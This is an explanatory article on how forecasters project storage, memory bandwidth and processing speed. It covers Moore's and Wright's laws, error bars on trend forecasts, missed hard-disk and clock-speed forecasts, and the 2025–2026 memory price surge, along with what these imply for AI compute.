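# Forecasting storage, processing speed and effective compute, and what hardware trends say about AI capability

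## What is measured, and how a trend becomes a forecast

Hardware forecasters project future computer performance and cost from past records. Engineers use these forecasts to plan products, and people who study artificial intelligence use them, less directly, to predict what AI will be able to do. Modern AI systems are produced by running enormous numbers of calculations on enormous amounts of data, so a forecast of cheaper calculation seems to imply more capable AI. How far that inference holds depends first on which of several possible quantities the hardware forecast measures.

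If a phone searches 10,000 of its owner's photographs for one face, and each photograph is 3 megabytes, the collection fills 30 gigabytes of the phone's storage. (A byte holds about one letter of plain text, a megabyte is a million bytes and a gigabyte is a billion.) The phone first has to move the photographs to its processor, which takes 30 seconds at one gigabyte per second. The processor then examines them using floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Its speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. If the recognition program needs 5 billion FLOP per photograph, a chip that manages a trillion FLOP/s finishes the whole collection in 50 seconds.

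If a programmer finds a method that recognises the face equally well with half the operations, the arithmetic drops to 25 seconds on the same phone because each operation achieves more. AI researchers combine this kind of gain with hardware growth in a measure called effective compute. If the phone reads and calculates at the same time, it now spends part of the search waiting for photographs to load, and a faster chip would not shorten that wait.

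### Storing, moving and transforming

In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, two researchers at MIT, divided information technology by whether it stores, transports or transforms data. A phone's capacity measures how much data it can store, its delivery rate measures how fast it transports data, and its FLOP/s measures how fast it transforms data. The scheme covers only machines, so it leaves out better methods that programmers find.

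Dividing technologies by function allows comparisons over long periods, because functions outlast devices. A mechanical calculator has no transistors to count, but its calculations per second per dollar can be compared with those of an electronic computer. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, defined such a measure as output divided by input. Koh and Magee used six: data stored per unit of volume, data carried per second, calculations per second, and a version of each that includes cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) later reanalysed the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century, and they run from punch cards to optical disks, from single cables to optical fibre, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Each series includes only the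 machines that beat all earlier ones, so it tells us little about the average machine of its day.

Rates of progress differ considerably between technologies. In 2008, Koh and Magee extended the method to energy in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*. They put progress at 19–37% a year in information technology and 3–13% in energy technology, and found no sudden jumps in either field when one kind of device displaced another. The rates vary more across finer categories. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reprints a table by Christopher Benson and Magee with yearly rates of 43% for storage on chips, 32% for magnetic storage, 27% for optical storage and 14% for sending information over electrical lines.

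Those rates describe the technology, but the world's total capacity also grows because people buy more machines. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that total for 1986 to 2007. General-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year, two-way telecommunication 28%, stored information 23% and one-way broadcasting 6%. Over the 21 years, computing capacity therefore grew about 15,000-fold and storage about 77-fold. They estimated that in 2007 the world could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes, counted after the best available compression, and its general-purpose computers could execute 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. At that speed, the computers could have executed one instruction for every stored byte in about 45 seconds. The growth rates imply that this would have taken more than two hours in 1986.

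López and Hilbert (2012) explain in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* that they measured storage and computing as installed capacity, whether or not anybody used it, but telecommunication as the data people actually sent. The telecommunication figure is therefore not fully comparable with the other two, but this does not affect the gap between computing and storage.

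### Growth rates, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Writers on these trends switch between three ways of stating the same growth. A growth rate *g* is the percentage added each year. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at that rate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100. The conversions are:

- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)
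- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀(1 + *g*)
- years to grow tenfold = 1 / log₁₀(1 + *g*)

Computing capacity growing at 58% a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.58 = 0.693 / 0.457, or about 1.5 years. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, which collects data on the field, lists each current rate as a yearly factor, a doubling time and orders of magnitude per year. The table shows some of these rates beside the older world totals.

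| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World broadcasting, 1986–2007 | 6% | 11.9 years | 0.03 | 40 years | Hilbert and López |
| World storage, 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years | 0.09 | 11 years | Hilbert and López |
| World telecommunication, 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years | 0.11 | 9 years | Hilbert and López |
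| World general-purpose computing, 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years | 0.20 | 5 years | Hilbert and López |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 5.8 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.4 years | Epoch AI |

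Growth rates are easy to misread. Growth of 5× a year means that each year's figure is five times the last, an increase of 400%. A percentage fall in cost is also smaller than the matching rise in what a dollar buys. If a unit of computing gets 50% cheaper every year, a dollar buys 100% more each year. Statisticians avoid this mismatch by using natural logarithms, in which a fall and the matching rise have the same size. For example, a logarithmic rate of −0.50 a year multiplies the cost by e^−0.5, or 0.61, so the cost falls by 39% and a dollar buys 65% more. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line (Our World in Data, *What is Moore's Law?*, 2023), which forecasters usually extend with a ruler or a regression.

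### Moore's law and Wright's law

The best-known forecast made by extending a trend line is Gordon Moore's. In 1965, Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, projected from only a handful of data points that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Over a decade, that revision cuts the projected growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

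Later writers turned Moore's observation into a general statement about any technology: its unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year. With *t* for time in years, and *C* and *a* as constants fitted to the data,

cost = *C* · e^(−*at*)

An older rule leaves the calendar out. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from the manufacture of aeroplanes, that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production means every unit made so far. With *x* for that total,

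cost = *C* · *x*^(−*w*)

Wright's law is usually interpreted as learning by doing, meaning that manufacturers get better by making things, so a firm or a government can speed up progress by ordering more. In the general form of Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, so ordering more has no effect.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, and did worse mainly at long horizons. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past data well, but its extra flexibility had let it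 fit the noise, and its forecasts were so bad that the team dropped it from the comparison.

Devendra Sahal had proposed the explanation for this near-tie decades earlier. Suppose production of some component doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts its cost by 20%. Then the cost falls 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the price record whether the passage of time or the growth in production caused the fall. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all their cases. The follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors one by one and found that the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

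Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If output of the component began to double every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% cost cut every year, while Moore's would still predict 20% every two years. AI chips may be an example, since their quarterly sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year. The historical data do little to show which law is better, because output grew steadily in most of the 62 series. In his 2008 slides, Magee favored Moore's law and called time the more fundamental variable, but Wright's law did slightly better in the hindcasts. Using Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which adds its own error. This is a practical reason why most hardware forecasts extrapolate over time instead.

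Forecast accuracy depends more on the technology than on the law used to predict its progress. In the 2013 tests, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Technologies can improve steadily even when no industry believes in the trend. According to an old objection, Moore's law held because companies believed in it, wrote it into their roadmaps and worked to stay on schedule. Magee replied that more than 40 long-run cases show similarly regular improvement, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and that Moore's law was the only one anyone had predicted. Calculating machines had also improved by seven orders of magnitude before Moore described his trend. The roadmaps may still have helped keep chips to their particular rate.

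### How wide the error bars should be

A trend line gives one number for each future year, but a planner also needs to know how far off that number may be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) develops a way to estimate this error and tests it on 53 technologies.

They began by changing what a forecast starts from. Ordinary regression draws the best line through all the data and reads the forecast off that line, even when the latest price lies well away from it. The 2013 study had forecast solar electricity in this way, at a time when recent prices stood above the trend, and its curve drops sharply in the first forecast year for no other reason. Farmer and Lafond instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

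*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost and *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The last term, *n*, is a random shock with standard deviation *K*, the technology's yearly volatility. Each year starts from the level where the previous one ended, so shocks persist and accumulate.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds *τ* times the estimated drift. This can go wrong in two ways. The future brings *τ* new shocks, whose combined variance is *K*²*τ*. The estimate of the drift is also off, because it rests on only *m* past yearly changes. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by *τ*, so it contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together:

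variance of the forecast error ≈ *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With a volatility of 0.2, 20 years of data and a forecast 10 years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15. Multiplying by 0.04 gives a variance of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Since *y* is a logarithm, that means a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2, in either direction. Among the 53 technologies, those with a volatility of 0.2 typically had costs that fell about 21% a year, which brings them to a tenth of the starting level in a decade. The forecast is then a tenth of today's cost, with a roughly two-in-three chance that the actual figure falls between a twentieth and a fifth. At two standard deviations, which should cover about 95% of outcomes, the factor is 4.7 in either direction.

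Computer hardware is more volatile than this example. Farmer and Lafond estimated *K* at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. With the same 20 years of data and the same horizon, the one-standard-deviation factors become 2.5, 3.5 and 4.4. In their data, technologies that improved faster generally did so less steadily. Costs for these three fell at logarithmic rates of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.45 a year, so even with such wide bands there was little doubt that they would fall over a decade.

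The formula also shows that forecasts are less accurate when the record is short. With 5 yearly changes instead of 20, the bracket in the worked case doubles to 30 and the factor rises to 3. Worse, a short record gives a poor estimate of *K* itself. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which adds 12% at *m* = 20, doubles it at *m* = 5 and has no finite value at *m* = 3. Several AI trends that people now quote have records about this short. Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year uses data starting in 2023. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Quarterly data give more points, but neighbouring quarters share many of the same products, so they provide less independent information than the number of points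 suggests.

Farmer and Lafond tested the theory with more than 6,000 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of prices. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The cause appears to be that successive shocks tend to be similar, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well, and it raises the factor of 2.2 in the worked case to about 2.8. They detected no bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, where they had less data, progress was somewhat slower than forecast.

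A statistical forecast with an error of nearly threefold over ten years does no worse than expert opinion did in the one case the paper cites, where experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. The statistical forecast also comes with a tested estimate of its own error.

### What the error bars leave out

The test favours technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. The error bars therefore apply to technologies that did improve over their recorded history, and a forecaster looking at a young trend cannot be sure that the technology will be one of these. The measured errors do include breaks in trend among the remaining 53, and Farmer and Lafond argue that such breaks are neither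 large nor common enough to prevent forecasting. That is a fair reading of the average case, but it does not help a forecaster predict when a particular trend will break.

The model does not include physical limits. Its drift stays constant forever, and its random walk has no floor. Fitting an S-shaped curve instead does not reliably solve this, because data from the early part of such a curve hardly constrain its ceiling. When Magee fitted one to Moore's original figures, he got a ceiling below 10⁴ for a quantity that had reached about 10⁹ by 2008. A limit has to come from physics or engineering, since it cannot be inferred in advance from past prices.

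The shape of the trend is uncertain too. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth in all six of Koh and Magee's long series, because doubling times had shrunk over the century. A curve with ever-shorter doubling times fitted better, but it reaches infinity in a finite year, so the trend would have to break before then. Two exponentials joined at a break also fitted better than one. These curves are close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards. Nordhaus, using his own measures of computing speed, had placed a break around the Second World War, but Nagy and colleagues repeat the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that a writer free to choose the segments can tell almost any story. A change in growth rate is also hard to reconcile with Koh and Magee's smooth transition from one device to the next. However, progress may continue through a change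 of technology without a jump but at a different rate, which would matter more to a ten-year forecast than the smoothness of the transition.

A trend can also mislead when the unit being counted changes. A price series that treats a 1950 television set and a 1990 one as equal misses most of the improvement. A modern transistor likewise differs from the separate component that had the same name in the 1950s. Forecasts can also fail when engineers stop improving the measured quantity and improve something else. This happened with forecasts of processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second. Forecasts of hard-disk prices missed as well. Calculations per dollar showed much less of a break over the same years. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended Koh and Magee's series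 with newer processors and found that computations per dollar had so far stayed on their exponential trend.

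## Storage and memory: capacity, cost and bandwidth

Computers store data in several kinds of device because no single kind is large, cheap and fast at once. Hard disks and flash chips hold files for years and keep them when the power is off, while DRAM, the working memory, loses its contents. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted beside an AI chip (a processor for training and running neural networks), so that data reaches the chip many times faster than from ordinary DRAM.

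Density is the number of bits stored per unit area of disk or chip, and bandwidth is the rate at which a device delivers data. Latency is the wait between a request and the first byte. The table gives rough figures for current devices.

| Device | Latency | Bandwidth | What forecasters usually track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 5 milliseconds | 0.3 GB/s | Density, cost per byte |
| Flash drive | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 GB/s | Cost per byte |
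| DRAM module | 0.0001 milliseconds | 40 GB/s | Cost per byte |
| HBM stack | 0.0001 milliseconds or slightly more | 1,000 GB/s or more | Capacity and bandwidth per AI chip |

### Hard disks and a forecast that missed

*Kryder's Law*, a 2005 Scientific American article, named the rapid growth of disk density after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Density had risen from about 100 megabits per square inch around 1990 to 110 gigabits in 2005, or roughly 60% a year. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed slower growth of 40% a year, close to the 41% average that StorageNewsletter gives for 1956 to 2014.

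Kryder and Kim projected the capacity and price of disk drives in 2020 to see whether any newer kind of memory could be cheaper by then. They calculated that a drive with two 2.5-inch disks, the size made for laptops, would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on their paper, gives 14 terabytes. At 40% growth a year, density would increase about 40-fold in 11 years (1.4¹¹). A disk of this size held about 0.3 terabytes in 2009, so two would have reached about 24 terabytes by 2020, which matches neither published figure.

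Actual drives missed all three forecasts by a wide margin. Even in 2024 the largest 2.5-inch drives held 1 terabyte per disk, so a two-disk drive in 2020 stored 2 terabytes at most. Density had grown 3.3-fold at best, or about 12% a year, instead of the forecast 40-fold. Disk storage still cost about $14 per terabyte at the end of 2022, compared with the forecast of about $1.

By 2014, halfway through the forecast period, it was already clear that drives would not reach 20 terabytes per disk by 2020. Small drives then held about 500 gigabytes per disk, so reaching that target would have taken a 40-fold rise in six years (The Register, 2014). Other industry forecasts were also too high, including one by a product planner at Hitachi's disk business (The Register, 2009) and one by an industry consortium that assumed density would grow 30% a year (AIwire, *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by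 ’25*, 2014).

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome | Source of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.4 terabits per square inch by 2013–14 | 1 terabit in April 2014 | 2.4 | The Register |
| 2009 | 40 terabytes in a two-disk 2.5-inch drive by 2020 | 2 terabytes at most | 20 | Kryder and Kim |
| 2014 | 100-terabyte drives by 2025 | 36 terabytes in January 2025 | 2.8 | AIwire |

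The forecasts would have been more useful with error bars. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of disk price volatility, with 20 years of data, gives a two-standard-deviation forecast error of about a factor of 14 over 11 years. If density is as volatile as price, the 12-fold miss in density growth is just within that range. However, random error does not explain why all three forecasts were too high. DSHR's Blog (2013), written by the storage engineer David Rosenthal, had already observed that disk makers' roadmaps tend to be optimistic.

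### Why disk density stalled

A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Fitting more bits into the same area takes smaller grains, but ordinary heat can flip the magnetisation of a very small grain and destroy the data, which is called the superparamagnetic effect. Engineers can use a material that resists flipping, but then the drive's write head is too weak to magnetise it.

The industry knew about this limit when it made its forecasts. In *Hard Drive Directions*, a set of Seagate slides, Anderson (2009) expected the recording method of the day to reach 0.5 to 1 terabit per square inch and to need further inventions after that. Anderson also assumed 40% yearly growth. Tom's Hardware later reported that density had stayed around 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years, so the estimate of the limit was good, but the forecasts failed because the replacement recording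 method came late.

That replacement was heat-assisted recording, in which a laser briefly heats a spot on the disk so that the head can write to a material that is harder to magnetize. Kryder's laboratory was working on it in 2005. After 2021 Seagate was still supplying its first such drives only to selected customers and inside its own storage systems. The method needs glass disks with a new magnetic layer and new heads, so manufacturers could not introduce it gradually.

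There were also commercial reasons. The 2005 article predicted that small disks would replace flash in phones and cameras, but flash replaced the disks. StorageNewsletter's *Moore's Law Turns 50* explains that disk makers lost much of their consumer market, cut their development budgets and spent what remained on fewer, safer projects. They also had to recover the cost of an advance from one product, while chip makers could spread it over processors, memory and communications.

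Disk makers also increased capacity by putting more disks in each drive. Their biggest models went from seven disks to nine and then ten, and capacity doubled from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 terabytes in 2021 with little gain in density. A forecaster who tracked capacity per drive would have recorded growth of 15% a year and missed most of the stall in density. But extra disks add to the cost of a drive, whereas denser disks had accounted for about three-quarters of the historical fall in cost per byte, according to Daniel Rosenthal.

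The 2011 floods in Thailand closed disk factories and pushed up prices, but they did not cause the slowdown in disk price declines, only made it worse. DSHR's Blog (2016) dates the slowdown to 2010. In 2014, two and a half years after the floods, a byte of disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

Kryder and Kim's main conclusion, that disks would remain cheaper per terabyte than any rival in 2020, was correct, but their numbers were less accurate. Flash narrowed the gap because its makers got around the expected limits by stacking memory cells in layers, but both technologies improved more slowly than the paper assumed disks would.

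The newest roadmap again assumes fast growth in the near term. Khan (2025) expects density to rise from about 1.5 terabits per square inch now to about 4 in 2028, which would take growth of nearly 40% a year, the rate that Kryder and Kim assumed. After 2028 the forecast is a more cautious 8% a year, reaching 10 terabits in 2040, 15 years later than the 2014 consortium expected.

Disk bandwidth grows more slowly than density. Density rises when bits are packed closer along each track and when the tracks are packed closer together, but at a given rotation speed only the first change brings more bits past the head each second. If both improve equally, density growth of 40% raises bandwidth by a factor of √1.4, or about 18%, close to the 20% in Anderson's slides. Reading a full disk therefore takes longer with each generation. At 0.3 gigabytes per second, reading a 20-terabyte drive takes about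 19 hours.

### DRAM: cheaper bits, but the same wait

The price of DRAM fell by about 36% a year in the data that Farmer and Lafond used. The fall later slowed. *Compute Is Easy, Memory Is Harder And Harder*, an article from The Next Platform, attributes this to the growing difficulty of making memory denser.

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. Manufacturers could shrink the transistor much as they did in processors, but the capacitor was harder to shrink because it must hold enough charge to distinguish a one from a zero. As the capacitor got narrower, engineers had to make it taller to hold enough charge. Each new generation therefore took more manufacturing effort and saved less money per bit.

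Latency has barely improved. To read a bit, a DRAM chip connects the capacitor that stores it to a long wire and waits while an amplifier detects a small change in voltage. Shorter wires would make this faster, but the chip would need more amplifiers for the same number of bits, and customers mostly wanted cheap memory. A standard DDR-400 module from the early 2000s delivers 3.2 gigabytes per second, and data from an already open row starts to arrive after about 15 nanoseconds. A DDR5-4800 module from the 2020s delivers 38 gigabytes per second after about 16 nanoseconds. Engineers raised the bandwidth twelvefold by reading many cells at once and sending the bits out faster, but neither change shortens the wait for the first bit.

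### High-bandwidth memory and AI chips

The bandwidth of a memory device is the number of its data wires multiplied by the bits each wire carries per second. An ordinary DRAM module has 64 data wires, while a stack of HBM has 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. This many wires is practical because the stack sits right next to the processor. SemiAnalysis describes HBM as balancing capacity and bandwidth but costing much more to produce than ordinary DRAM.

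Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that memory capacity and bandwidth both doubled about every four years across 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. The 90% interval is three to six years for capacity and three to five for bandwidth. Nvidia's announced specifications for its later chips allow a rough test of that trend. The GB300 and Vera Rubin are modules that combine several processors, so the table gives figures for one GPU in each.

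| Nvidia chip | Year | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| GB300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

From the H100 to Rubin, memory capacity grew 3.6-fold and bandwidth 6.6-fold in about four years. Under the 2023 trend, each would have doubled in that time. The doubling time was about 2.2 years for capacity and 1.5 years for bandwidth.

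Part of this gain comes from Nvidia joining two large pieces of silicon and selling them as one GPU, which it has done since the B200. Each piece in Rubin has 144 gigabytes of memory and 11 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Since the H100, capacity per piece has grown only 1.8-fold, slightly slower than Epoch AI's trend, while bandwidth per piece has grown 3.3-fold, still well ahead of the trend. The table also covers only five flagship products from one company, while Epoch AI's trend covers 47 chips. It shows that the best chips now gain bandwidth faster than the old trend, but is weaker evidence about capacity.

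The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing much faster than bandwidth per chip. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 4.0 to 4.5). Epoch multiplied each quarter's shipments by each chip's bandwidth. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, so Epoch estimated the mix from public statements and news reports.

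If bandwidth per chip doubles every 1.5 years, it grows 1.6-fold a year, and the number of chips must grow about 2.6-fold a year to account for the growth in total bandwidth. With the older four-year doubling time, the number of chips would have to grow 3.4-fold a year. In either case, buying more chips contributed more to the growth than better chips did. The count also starts near zero in 2022, which makes early growth look fast, and it includes chips that buyers have not yet installed or have already retired.

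### The memory shortage of 2025–2026

AI chips used more than 90% of all the HBM made in 2025. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, so when these companies moved capacity to HBM, they made less memory for servers, laptops and phones.

Prices then rose at a rate unmatched by any trend described so far. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports an increase of 80–90% in the first quarter, citing the research firm Counterpoint. TrendForce, another research firm, put the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together, these increases multiply the price by about 4.5 to 4.8 in nine months.

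Sales figures support that estimate. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports Counterpoint's finding that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments had grown only about 4%. Average revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold (4.69 / 1.04). Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes tenfold price increases for some chips, and a new Motorola phone that costs more than its predecessor but has half the storage.

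Memory was already the largest part of an AI chip's component cost before most of these increases. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that memory's share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which don't overlap, though they would if every component cost were wrong in the least favourable direction at once. Spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

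Estimates of memory's share of all data-centre spending vary more. Deloitte puts it at roughly 30% for the largest cloud companies in 2026. TrendForce, in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), puts it at 47% of their total capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when it expects the total to grow by half. Spending on everything except memory would then fall by about 9% in 2027, during a construction boom, so the 68% figure is hard to accept without some reason for that fall.

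Price increases were slowing by late 2026, but supply was still tight. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that fourth-quarter prices would rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less DRAM for two or three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expects total DRAM output to keep growing through 2028. Both can be right only if Han's sources mean the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

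Analysts disagree about how the shortage will end. In earlier cycles, high prices discouraged buyers and paid for new factories, and a glut followed. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that AI data centres have changed this cycle because their owners care more about getting memory than about its price. SK Hynix has sold its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and its finance chief expects tight supply through 2030, though as a seller the company has an incentive to predict scarcity.

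TrendForce's late-November forecast looks more like the old cycle with a longer delay. UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* reports that the firm expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, or from the fourth quarter of 2027 if demand weakens sooner. New factories should start production in 2028, which supports the forecast, but the forecast also depends on data-centre construction slowing around the same time.

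### When a falling price turns upward

The 4.5-fold rise in DRAM's price shows how much a price forecast depends on its method. A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's DRAM figures in late 2025 would have expected the price to fall to 0.64 of its level within a year. The actual price was seven times that forecast, an error of about five standard deviations. DRAM's price had been falling more slowly since their data ended, so it is fairer to assume no fall at all, but the error is still almost four standard deviations.

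The next DRAM price forecast is harder because it depends on the starting point. If the old 36% yearly fall resumes from the latest price, DRAM returns to its 2025 price after a little over three years and stays seven times above the old trend line indefinitely. Extending the old trend line instead implies that the price will immediately fall to a seventh of its current level. After a shortage, the price path lies somewhere between these cases, since new factories can undo much of the increase but take years to build.

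A short price record makes the problem worse. If a forecaster has five yearly changes that average a 36% fall and adds the 4.5-fold rise as a sixth, the average fall shrinks to 12% a year. Over ten years, a 36% annual fall cuts the price to about a ninetieth of its starting level, while a 12% fall cuts it to less than a third.

Higher memory prices also affect forecasts of AI chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% yearly growth uses purchases up to the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Memory makes up 63% of component cost, so doubling its price raises the total component cost by 63%. If chip prices rose by the same percentage, that would cancel more than a year of improvement. But chips sell for well above their component cost, so if manufacturers passed on only the extra dollars, chip prices would rise by a smaller percentage.

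EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. Manufacturers can respond by using less memory per GPU. ITHome relays reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of eight layers instead of the planned twelve for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. This would cut each GPU's capacity by a third and let the same supply of DRAM serve 50% more GPUs.

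## Processing speed: chips, price and total compute

Each arithmetic unit on a processor completes a fixed number of operations per clock cycle. The chip's peak speed is the number of units, times the operations each completes per cycle, times the cycles per second. Nvidia's GTX 580, a graphics chip from 2010, had 512 units that each did 2 floating-point operations per cycle at 1.54 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second), for a peak of 1.58 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

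Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 16,896 of these units running at 1.98 GHz, which gives 67 trillion FLOP/s. The extra units account for a factor of 33 in this 42-fold gain, and the faster clock for only 1.3. The H100 also has special units for multiplying matrices. With those units and numbers stored in fewer bits, it reaches 990 trillion FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI, a further 15-fold gain.

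### More transistors and the end of faster clocks

Extra units need extra transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion, compared with 3 billion in the GTX 580. Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, calculated in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that transistor counts on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the first one in 1971. He also reported that clock rates had risen 50-fold in the 1990s.

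Dennard scaling explains how clock rates could rise without chips overheating. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly

power = *C* · *V*² · *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. If everything shrinks by a factor of 1.4, *C* falls by 1.4, *V*² falls by 2, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore halves. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a square millimetre of chip uses the same power as before and can do 2.8 times as much switching.

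This stopped around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leak grows about tenfold for each cut of roughly 0.1 volts in the voltage at which the transistor turns on. With *V* fixed, the same shrink leaves power per transistor unchanged at the higher clock rate, so power per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock rate because holding it constant limits that increase to 1.4-fold.

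Clock rates had been rising faster than Dennard scaling allowed. Features on Intel's chips shrank 5.6-fold in the 1990s, from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres, which under Dennard scaling allowed a 5.6-fold faster clock. Gelsinger attributed a 13-fold gain to manufacturing and a further 4-fold gain to chip design. He warned that power would become prohibitive if the trends continued, but in the same paper he predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

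Other Intel forecasts were similar. Grevstad's *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (2001) reported that the company expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz, and AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reproduces a company claim that future 10 GHz processors would run at under 1 volt. In March 2002 Gelsinger expected a typical desktop computer to run at 30 GHz by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). By the time the 3 GHz Pentium 4 was about to go on sale, he had halved that figure to 15 GHz in a speech that IT World Canada covered.

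| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome | Source of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Over 250 MHz in 2000 | 1.5 GHz | 0.17 | Gelsinger |
| February 2001 | 20–30 GHz in 2010 | About 3.5 GHz | 6–9 | Gelsinger |
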